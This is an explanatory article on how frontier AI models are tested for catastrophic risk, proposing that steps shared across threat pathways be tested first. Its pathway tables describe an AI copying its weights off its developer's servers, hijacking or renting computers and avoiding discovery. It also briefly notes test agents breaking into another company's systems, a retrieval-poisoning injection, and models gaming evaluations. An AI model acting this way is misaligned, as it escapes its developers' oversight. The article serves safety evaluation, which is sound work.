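# Testing AI capabilities that many catastrophe pathways share

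## How AI models are tested for catastrophic risk, and the proposal to test shared steps first

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do when testers help it perform at its best. Without this help, a model may score low because it refuses a question it could have answered or lacks the right tools for a programming task. The developer then does not learn what a determined user could get out of the model. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means working around refusals, connecting the model to software tools and allowing it more computing power per attempt.

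Evaluations vary widely in the resources they require and the strength of the evidence they provide. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers the range. Automated question sets, such as LAB-Bench for practical biology research, require few resources and run quickly, but they give only a partial view of what a model can do. Uplift studies, which require far more resources, measure how much using a model increases an actor's chance of success, speed or scale. Typically, researchers ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed.

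Developers run most of these tests themselves, usually before they release a model. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also run their own. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They would focus more on alignment, safeguards and monitoring than on raw capability.

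### From a test result to a decision

Developers use the results to apply their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document that sets out in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, how the developer will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which safeguards are needed. Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of this is voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report*, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk.

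OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In cyber security, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, partly for this reason and partly because agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems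 of another company, Hugging Face.

In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been trained on the benchmark's material, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer, all in the browser component V8. Astra did well on that version too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it built an attack that began with a browser opening a file and ended with commands running on the host computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

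### Tests by risk domain

Developers group these thresholds, and the tests behind them, by risk domain, such as biological weapons, cyber attack or loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version), for example, uses four domains. For each main threshold, it recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

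| Risk domain | Main threshold, abridged | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Large, systematic changes to people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
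| Machine learning research and misalignment | AI progress well above historical rates because of the model's use | 3 |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Google sets a threshold by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. Its testers write evaluations for those scenarios and set an alert level meant to be triggered before a model reaches the threshold. Other developers' frameworks look broadly similar. In METR's comparison, the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. Only some developers cover persuasion, deception or a model that copies itself to new servers.

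Developers that sort risks by domain still notice overlaps. Google writes that any risk assessment will have to look at "cross-cutting" capabilities such as reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding, though it sets no threshold for these on their own. It also treats automated AI research as a risk factor for several kinds of severe harm. This seems to be a large part of why that domain gets the strictest security in the table, because someone with unrestricted use of a model that can automate AI research could build models that cross the other thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic similarly expects that automated AI research alone could make the other threats on its list develop very quickly.

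The idea that one capability can matter to many risks is already in use, at least for AI research. Google's framework does not apply it to more ordinary steps, such as getting money or materials, which a biological attack, a cyber attack and an escaped model might all require. The proposal to test shared steps first focuses on steps like these, which are more specific than "reasoning" but less specific than "biological weapons".

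### Shared steps and hard steps

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm, by which steps and with which resources. A pathway is a sequence or combination of steps that leads to a catastrophe, and a threat model may contain several. A chokepoint capability is one that pathways in several threat models depend on. A bottleneck is the hardest step to complete within one pathway, whether or not other pathways share it.

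A chokepoint is a capability that many pathways share, even if it is easy to acquire, while a bottleneck is the step most likely to stop people attempting a particular pathway. In three invented pathways, a small group makes and releases a pathogen, a gang disables a power grid, and an AI model keeps itself running on rented servers against its developer's wishes. All three involve paying suppliers without attracting attention, but only the first involves growing a pathogen in a laboratory. If covert payment is fairly easy and nearly everyone who tries the laboratory work fails, then covert payment is the chokepoint and the laboratory work is the bottleneck of the first pathway.

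To illustrate why this matters for testing, suppose that all three pathways require covert payment, which succeeds nine times in ten, and that each has one further step of its own, which succeeds one time in fifty. Each pathway then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. A model that makes payment certain raises each probability to 0.02, adding 0.006 across the three. A model that doesn't help with payment but raises the success rate of the laboratory step, which only the first pathway contains, from one in fifty to one in ten raises that pathway's probability to 0.09. This adds 0.072, twelve times as much. The result depends heavily on how often payment succeeds without the model's help. If it succeeded only one time in ten, a model that made it certain would multiply the probability of all three pathways by ten, and help with payment would be the greater danger by a wide margin.

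A capability can also be both difficult and shared by several pathways. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems is difficult and is useful in both pathways.

The proposal consists of two claims:

- Testers should identify the steps that several pathways share, and should look for them across risk domains instead of only within each one.
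- The number of pathways that run through a step should set its priority for testing.

A list of shared steps might be useful even if the number of pathways that share a step is a poor guide to its priority. The list could help teams avoid duplicate work or notice that a result from the cyber team bears on biological risk. Both identifying and counting shared steps are less reliable if steps with the same name need different skills in different pathways. Counting has a further problem, shown in the example above, where a step common to all three pathways mattered less than a step found in one.

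The order of tests matters because developers don't have the resources to test every step of every pathway. The Frontier Model Forum lists resource constraints among the reasons developers choose one kind of assessment over another. The methods that give the strongest evidence take a long time and need human experts, such as virologists to design laboratory trials. Developers can also put only limited effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's capabilities. Google warns that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its own tests have to err on the side of caution. Outside evaluators depend on the access a developer grants. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes it harder to test them well.

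Developers already set priorities under these limits, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with pathways. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It does so partly because automated AI research could speed up other threats, as mentioned above, and partly because AI research is easier to assess.

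### Karnofsky's tripwires and what became of them

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was an early public attempt to say how such a list should be drawn up. A tripwire here is a capability threshold with a promise attached. If a model has the capability, the developer promises to have certain protections in place, and to delay if they are not. Karnofsky observed that companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, and he proposed criteria. A tripwire should connect to a plausible threat model, and the protections it calls for should be hard enough to need planning ahead. Without those protections, the capability should pose a real chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. The capability should also be one that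 might arrive fairly soon, and its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could practically run.

This process produced six tripwires in four domains. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert, and strengthening the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. Two concern cyber operations: raising such a state to the level of the top intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

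None of the criteria is based on how many pathways a capability contributes to. Karnofsky did shorten the list, however, by leaving out some capabilities for which another tripwire seemed a good proxy or early warning. For example, AI that could do research in many fields would create many separate risks, but he kept only AI research. This differs from counting pathways because a capability is chosen for predicting others, whether or not it is a step in the same pathways. The paper also describes overlaps that it does not use to rank capabilities. Strong cyber capabilities could help a state steal model weights, which might make it easier to steal the next generation's, and a model with extreme powers of persuasion could talk a developer's employees into dropping their safeguards.

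The list has held up fairly well. Automated AI research and weapons uplift remain standard thresholds, and Astra arguably comes close to the tripwire on software flaws less than two years after Karnofsky listed it. The commitments tied to the tripwires have changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

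Karnofsky supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release, he wrote that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

OpenAI kept the if-then form for Astra, but it too has started to ask for more than a threshold. In September 2026 it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under its current policy, Anthropic likewise asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and it says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed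 a threshold. The people who write the safety argument therefore have more say over which tests to run first than they would with a fixed list of tests.

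## Breaking a threat model into steps

Testers can only find the steps that several pathways share if someone has written the pathways out step by step. Developers' published frameworks don't always do this. Meta's, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps what could cause them, and describes scenarios in which someone uses an AI model for part of the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 50% for how precisely it had defined this method, and suggested that it identify the individual steps of each pathway with techniques such as fault trees or event trees. Fault trees work back from an unwanted event to its causes, and event trees work forward from a first event to its possible outcomes.

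### From a harm to a list of steps

Breaking a threat model into steps starts with the harm, the actor and what the actor already has. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario by its actor, its target and its "vector", or type of attack. For cyber attacks, it takes the actors from a RAND scale that runs from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then estimates how well the actor would do without AI, to work out how much a model adds.

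The steps on the list depend on the actor's starting resources. A small group may have to raise money and recruit staff, while a state weapons programme already has both. If testers don't clearly specify the actor, they will probably list some steps that the most likely attackers have already completed.

Next, testers list the steps, usually by starting from the damage and working backward through what has to happen before it. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary. They also leave out a step if an earlier one already covers the ways it could fail, to avoid counting the same failure twice.

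Testers then mark which steps the actor needs together (joined by AND gates in a fault tree) and which are alternatives (joined by OR gates). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) simplifies this by assuming that an attacker must succeed at every type of step on the list. This keeps the number of estimates manageable but hides the alternatives. Anyone looking for shared steps needs to see those alternatives, because a step matters less if an attacker can easily go around it.

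Finally, testers mark where an AI model could help a person and where it could act alone. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI agents could in theory carry out an entire cyber attack without human involvement. In Chin's biological pathway, by contrast, a person uses AI design software to help design, produce and release a biological agent.

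An AI model can also raise the risk without making any step easier, by drawing in more attackers or letting each one attack more often. Barrett and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the added risk, and none clearly dominated. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the result suggests that a list of steps captures only part of what an AI model changes. Testers should record the number of attackers and attempts separately.

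### Three pathways side by side

The table below applies this procedure to three pathways:

- **Infrastructure attack.** A well-funded group shuts down a large power facility. This loosely follows a scenario from Barrett and colleagues in which attackers cross from a facility's office network into the systems that control its equipment.
- **Biological attack.** A small group with no laboratory goes through the three stages that Chin names.
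- **Self-copying AI.** An AI model runs copies of itself where its developer can't shut them down. It can read its own weights but has no money and no other computers, so it has to rent computers or hijack them.

The other entries are illustrative.

| Step | Infrastructure attack | Biological attack | Self-copying AI | What an AI model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money | Already has it | Required | Only if it rents | Help or act alone |
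| Buy goods or services covertly | Required (servers) | Required (supplies) | Only if it rents | Help or act alone |
| Break into computers | Required | Not needed | Only if it hijacks | Help or act alone |
| Cross into control systems | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Help or act alone |
| Disrupt the equipment | Required | Not needed | Not needed | Help or act alone |
| Design | Not needed | Required | Not needed | Help |
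| Produce | Not needed | Required | Not needed | Help |
| Release | Not needed | Required | Not needed | Help |
| Move weights off the developer's servers | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Act alone |
| Start copies on other computers | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Act alone |
| Avoid discovery | Required | Required | Required | Help or act alone |

Buying covertly and avoiding discovery appear in all three pathways. Raising money and breaking into computers appear in two. The other seven steps, which include most of the specialist work, appear in one each.

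The number of pathways that need each step is less clear than it looks, because some steps have alternatives. The self-copying AI needs either money and a covert purchase, or a break-in. A developer that made covert buying impossible would block both human groups, but the AI could still hijack computers. Avoiding discovery is the only step that every pathway requires, whichever route the actor takes. The count also depends on the actors' resources. If the infrastructure attackers were a gang with no funds, raising money would appear in three pathways instead of two, even with no change in AI.

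### Tracing forwards and backwards

Backward tracing starts from the damage and lists the steps that lead to it, filling in one column of the table at a time. Forward tracing starts from a capability and lists the harms it could lead to, filling in one row at a time. Finding chokepoint capabilities requires complete rows, which backward tracing alone may not supply. For example, someone who works back from a power cut has no particular reason to notice that a skill needed to cause it would also help an AI model copy itself.

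Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, work in both directions. Probabilistic risk assessment is a set of methods, used in the nuclear and aerospace industries, for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are. Engineers normally apply it to a system with known parts that fail in known ways. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, so Wisakanto and colleagues go through its "aspects", which they sort into four categories:

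- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biochemistry or computer security;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as unrestricted Internet access;
- impact domains, the places where harm occurs, such as infrastructure, ecosystems or people's bodies.

Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Pathways start in the first three categories and end in the last. A step in the table can draw on several aspects. For example, a model might need planning ability, knowledge of how suppliers check their customers, and access to a payment account to buy supplies covertly.

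For each aspect, assessors carry out what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis. They hold every other aspect fixed, imagine this one at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask which new harms become possible. This produces a list of harms for each capability, so despite its name, the analysis is closer to a search for chokepoints than to a search for the hardest step in a pathway. Assessors consider the hardest step separately, when they estimate how likely the pathway is.

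Changing one aspect at a time can miss harms that arise only when two or more improve together. Assessors can therefore also go through pairs of aspects and ask what each pair makes possible. Larger combinations are too numerous to check one by one, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats. In their example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system could together allow attack planning that no two of them would allow.

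One forward trace starts with an AI system that can add outside documents to the store it consults when answering questions. An attacker slips in a document with hidden instructions, and the system files it. Later, while answering a routine question, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. A backward trace might start from mass manipulation of a society. That would require detailed models of human psychology, which in turn would require strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Assessors can use the backward traces to check whether the forward ones missed anything.

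The method favours breadth over detail. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors assign each scenario to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, then use a table to convert the pair into a risk level.

The method's scoring is not useful for ranking shared steps. A group of aspects with several scenarios receives the highest risk level among them, so that averaging doesn't dilute the worst one. A capability that leads to ten fairly serious harms therefore scores the same as a capability that leads to only one. Ranking capabilities by how many pathways they contribute to would require a different way of combining the results, though the search could stay the same. Wisakanto and colleagues list better models of overlapping pathways as future work. When their paper appeared, the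 workbook for applying the method was still in early user testing and they had not published full case studies.

### Starting from a few chosen scenarios

Murray and colleagues take the opposite approach and model a few scenarios in detail. They think the systematic search of Wisakanto and colleagues leaves assessors with a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". In their own cyber example, the lists of actors, targets and vectors give 560 possible combinations. They cut these down by asking which attacks have been common, which are realistic, and where AI would probably help most, while keeping a few novel ones for variety. They remove, for example, a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target.

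Barrett and colleagues ended up with nine scenarios after a similar process. Two involve infrastructure and differ only in the size of the facility. They included both to find out whether AI lets attackers take on larger, better-defended targets. The pair suits that question, but a count of shared steps would give every step in the attack two points for nearly the same pathway. Someone who removed near-duplicates more strictly would get a different ranking from the same 560 combinations.

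A short list also makes it harder to discover shared steps, because assessors choose the scenarios before they know which steps the scenarios have in common. But a short list lets experts attach numbers to each step, and without numbers it is hard to tell whether a shared step matters. Murray and colleagues write that shared steps are useful because developers can focus their safeguards on a capability that opens up a whole set of pathways. It might make sense to search broadly for candidate steps first, then build detailed scenarios around the ones that recur.

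### How finely to divide the steps

The number of pathways in which a step appears depends on how testers divide the pathways into steps. In the table, covert buying appears in three pathways, which ties it for the highest count. If testers split it into renting computers and ordering laboratory supplies, renting would appear in two pathways and ordering in one.

If testers merge the rows for raising money and covert buying into "obtain resources", the new step appears in all three pathways, and the table no longer records that the infrastructure attackers already had money. If they merge breaking into computers with moving weights off the developer's servers, as "get past computer security", the new step still appears in two pathways, but the table now shows the self-copying AI needing it whether it rents computers or hijacks them. Enough splitting leaves every step in only one pathway,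 while enough merging produces a single step, such as "carry out a complicated project", that appears in all of them.

Murray and colleagues divide a step until an expert can estimate its chance of success and they have covered each way AI could affect it. They stop earlier if picking out particular sub-steps would introduce more error than making a single overall estimate. As a rough check on whether an expert could judge steps of this size, they sent a cyber security reviewer twelve estimates, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer in one field.

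Finer steps are easier to match to a particular test, and they make it clearer where safeguards would help. They also take more work to estimate and can make the result less accurate. An expert who judges whether a state could get into a network draws on everything they know about such attacks, including methods that nobody listed. If several experts estimate small steps instead, each may imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

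For similar reasons, Barrett and colleagues chose the 14 broad tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, over attack trees, which map the possible routes through a system. Attack trees would have required them to treat one network as typical of its whole class and to make perhaps an impossible number of estimates from little data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses an even coarser model, which divides a cyber attack into only six parts. It covers just one of them, developing and deploying malware, because several coding benchmarks already existed. The choice of which steps to study can therefore depend on what testers are able to measure.

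*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cyber security, risk modelling and governance. The participants doubted that the data now available justified more complex models. For many risks the evidence is sparse or biased, and a detailed model can look more accurate than it is when its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. They preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for estimates that are right to within about a factor of ten.

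Jackson and colleagues add that the number of possible relationships between steps grows much faster than the number of steps. The infrastructure attack in the table has five steps left, which form ten pairs. Splitting each step in two would give ten steps and 45 pairs. Most current threat models treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

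These arguments are mostly about estimating risk within one pathway. Comparing pathways also requires a similar level of detail in every column, which is hard to achieve. Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent of ATT&CK exists for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. If testers used each field's vocabulary, a cyber attack might have 14 rows and a biological attack only three, one for each stage that Chin names.

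There is probably no single correct level of detail. A partial remedy is to repeat the count with coarser and finer steps and give more weight to a step that stays near the top. Jackson and colleagues make a similar recommendation for risk models in general, which is to build several with different assumptions and treat agreement on the order of priorities as a good sign, even when the estimates differ.

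### Pathways that nobody listed

Testers can't count a pathway that nobody has thought of, so the number of pathways listed for a step is a lower bound. The workshop participants said that many current methods of estimating total risk may in effect give lower bounds too, because a model covers only some of the ways that harm could happen. Jackson and colleagues think such estimates are still useful for finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards. The estimates are less useful for showing that a system is safe, which calls for an upper bound or a worst case. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, and even the best catalogues, which are in cyber security, are incomplete.

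The table's counts are lower bounds, so they may rank the steps in the wrong order. Suppose someone adds two pathways, one in which a spy agency steals an AI model's weights and one in which a gang disables a hospital's computers, both from machines they already control. Breaking into computers rises from two pathways to four and overtakes covert buying, which stays at three. The counts also don't measure how easily an actor could do without a step. If an insider could let the attackers into the power facility's control systems, they would no longer need to break in, so that step would matter less than the table suggests.

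The missing pathways are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted public attention over the most likely or most severe ones. Events without precedent don't appear in them at all. Chin gives only one scenario for each risk and says that others are plausible. Chin had to take the pathway for a sudden loss of control from a work of fiction, whereas cyber security has a long record of attacks. A count based on what is easiest to document would therefore tend to favour steps common in cyber attacks.

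Systematic lists of hazards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may focus too narrowly on the categories and examples they are given, and that their method can't fully deal with risks nobody has imagined.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends a more direct check, in which outside reviewers work out the pathways from scratch and then compare them with the developer's. The safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, covered models that Google DeepMind uses internally. Google DeepMind assumed that a model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and the ability to act stealthily.

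The reviewers found pathways that this assumption left out. A model could cause severe harm through ordinary unreliability, without any hidden aims. Staff who relied too heavily on AI could also let safety measures weaken, and a later model could exploit the gaps. An unreliable model could cause harm even if it showed no capacity for stealth in tests, although stealth would have appeared in every pathway on DeepMind's list and looked like an obvious place to start testing.

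## When two pathways need the same capability

Covert buying appears in every column of the table of three pathways above, but it is a chokepoint only if all three purchases require the same ability. The shared row label doesn't guarantee that they do. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for treating two measures as equivalent because they share a label. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives the example of two measures labeled "orderliness". One contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", and many people would agree with only one of these statements.

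The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to treat one thing as two because it has two names. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists now worry more about this mistake, partly because standard statistical tools can detect it. Sorting tests by domain probably encourages it, because a cyber team and a biology team could test the same skill under different names. Looking for shared steps helps prevent the jangle fallacy but makes the jingle fallacy more likely.

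### Three purchases called procurement

The illustrative purchases below could all go under "procurement". The first two come from the pathways above. The third belongs to a state weapons programme, which Karnofsky's tripwires treat separately from help to a non-expert.

| Purchase | Tasks | Main obstacles | What the buyer starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model rents computers | Choose a provider, pay, set up servers remotely | Identity and payment checks, monitoring for abuse | Technical skill, but no money or legal identity |
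| A small group buys regulated biological materials | Work out what it needs, order it, take delivery | Suppliers who check customers and orders, licensing rules | People and some money, but no laboratory |
| A state obtains industrial equipment | Specify the equipment, find a maker, ship and install it | Export controls, customs, foreign intelligence services | Money, engineers and experienced buyers |

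An AI model could probably handle the entire first purchase, because it all happens online. The hard part of the second is the supplier's decision about whether the customer is legitimate, and knowing a lot of biology doesn't settle that. The state already employs professional equipment buyers, so a model that is merely competent at purchasing would add little.

The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar distinction when it discusses how to choose tests. Testing whether a model can help someone build a chemical or biological weapon differs from testing whether it can help someone steal one, even though a coarse list of steps might call both "obtain a weapon".

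### Criteria for sameness

Three criteria seem useful for deciding whether a step in two pathways is one capability:

- the actor has to do the same tasks;
- the same obstacles stand in the way;
- success in one pathway predicts success in the other.

The first criterion is the easiest to check but also the easiest to satisfy with a vague description. For example, all three purchases consist of finding a seller, paying and taking delivery.

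Comparing obstacles makes this mistake less likely. For example, the infrastructure attackers and a self-copying AI might use the same techniques to break into computers, but the attackers have to get into one particular, well-defended network, while the AI can use any poorly defended machine it finds. A model that did well on a test with weak targets might be no help in attacking the power facility.

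The third criterion matters most to testers because they can use it to judge whether one result can replace another. But two unrelated abilities can meet it if both improve with each new generation of models, because scores on one will then predict scores on the other. A correlation also reflects only relative performance, so the model that ranks first on two tests might succeed at renting servers nine times in ten and at obtaining regulated materials one time in a hundred.

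*Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline* (Blötner, 2025) recommends also comparing how two measures correlate with outside criteria. If success at renting servers correlated with skill at using a web browser, while success at buying materials correlated with skill at persuading people, the two purchases would probably need separate tests.

By the first two criteria, "procurement" seems to cover at least three separate capabilities. The infrastructure attackers and the self-copying AI are the closest match because both rent servers, but even they differ in what they start with. Test results are needed to determine whether the third criterion holds.

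Narrower labels can have the same problem. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI looked at two skills involved in breaking into computers: finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure the second skill, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

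The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations was more than three times the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the code library curl, which other AI tools had already examined. Someone who tested only exploit writing could easily have overestimated how much the model had improved at finding flaws.

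### Whether a test measures what it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. Likewise, a developer who tests procurement wants to know whether the model could obtain the goods, and a purchase on a mock website may be weak evidence of that.

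*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides validity into several questions, which roughly match the criteria above. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the relevant domain. Convergent and discriminant evidence concerns whether scores relate as expected to similar and different abilities. Predictive and ecological validity concern whether scores support claims about future behaviour or behaviour outside the test.

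Biology tests, for example, can leave out a step that an attacker would have to complete. Meta acknowledged in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that its tests focus on knowledge and experimental design and don't cover every capability that could help in practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that uplift studies remove some of the obstacles attackers would face, such as getting access to laboratories and materials. Such a study can show that a model helps novices with laboratory work, but not whether they could have bought the materials, because the organisers supplied them.

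Models can also score well on a test without having the ability it is named for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes biology benchmarks that a model can solve from simple features of a genetic sequence, such as its length. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an even simpler shortcut in R-Judge, a test where models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches).

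Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones at least somewhat.

These problems may be common, because many benchmark designers don't check for them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap*.

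*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies for construct, content and external validity. None had high external validity, which is the extent to which results hold outside the test. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is better evidence about the quality of tests than about what models can do now.

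Uuk and colleagues also suggest that money spent on testing self-copying and persuasion serves more than one purpose, because both capabilities matter to misuse as well as loss of control. This is essentially the argument for testing shared steps, but it holds only if the same test is valid for both risks, which isn't guaranteed. A criminal who wanted an AI model to spread could give it money and accounts, so a test that requires the model to obtain these itself could underestimate the misuse risk.

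### How strongly scores correlate

Tests that share a label don't always agree. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks of "agent safety", and the benchmarks ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B did best at not completing harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. The two tests that agreed most both measured compliance with harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. These tests measure how models behave more than what they can do, but the results suggest that a shared task predicts agreement between tests better than a shared label does.

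The study also shows that a small sample can mislead. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other when seven models were tested, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

Capability benchmarks agree much more. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A difference in subject is therefore a surprisingly poor guide to whether two benchmarks will rank models differently.

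Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Others covered models released many years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

A more demanding question is whether one general factor explains most of the variation between models. Researchers find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of that variation as possible, then calculate its share of the total. Four recent analyses reached very different figures: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and *CogBattery* (2026).

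| Analysis | Tests | Models | Share of variation explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge | 19 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Ten widely used benchmarks | 156 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Those with at least eight scores | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | Cognitive tasks also given to people | 54 | 39% |

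The methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. With only five tests, the first factor would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated. Still, the general factor seems strongest on a few similar benchmarks and weaker on more varied tasks.

It may also be weakening over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. This evidence is weak at best, because the first group contained eight models and the second only four.

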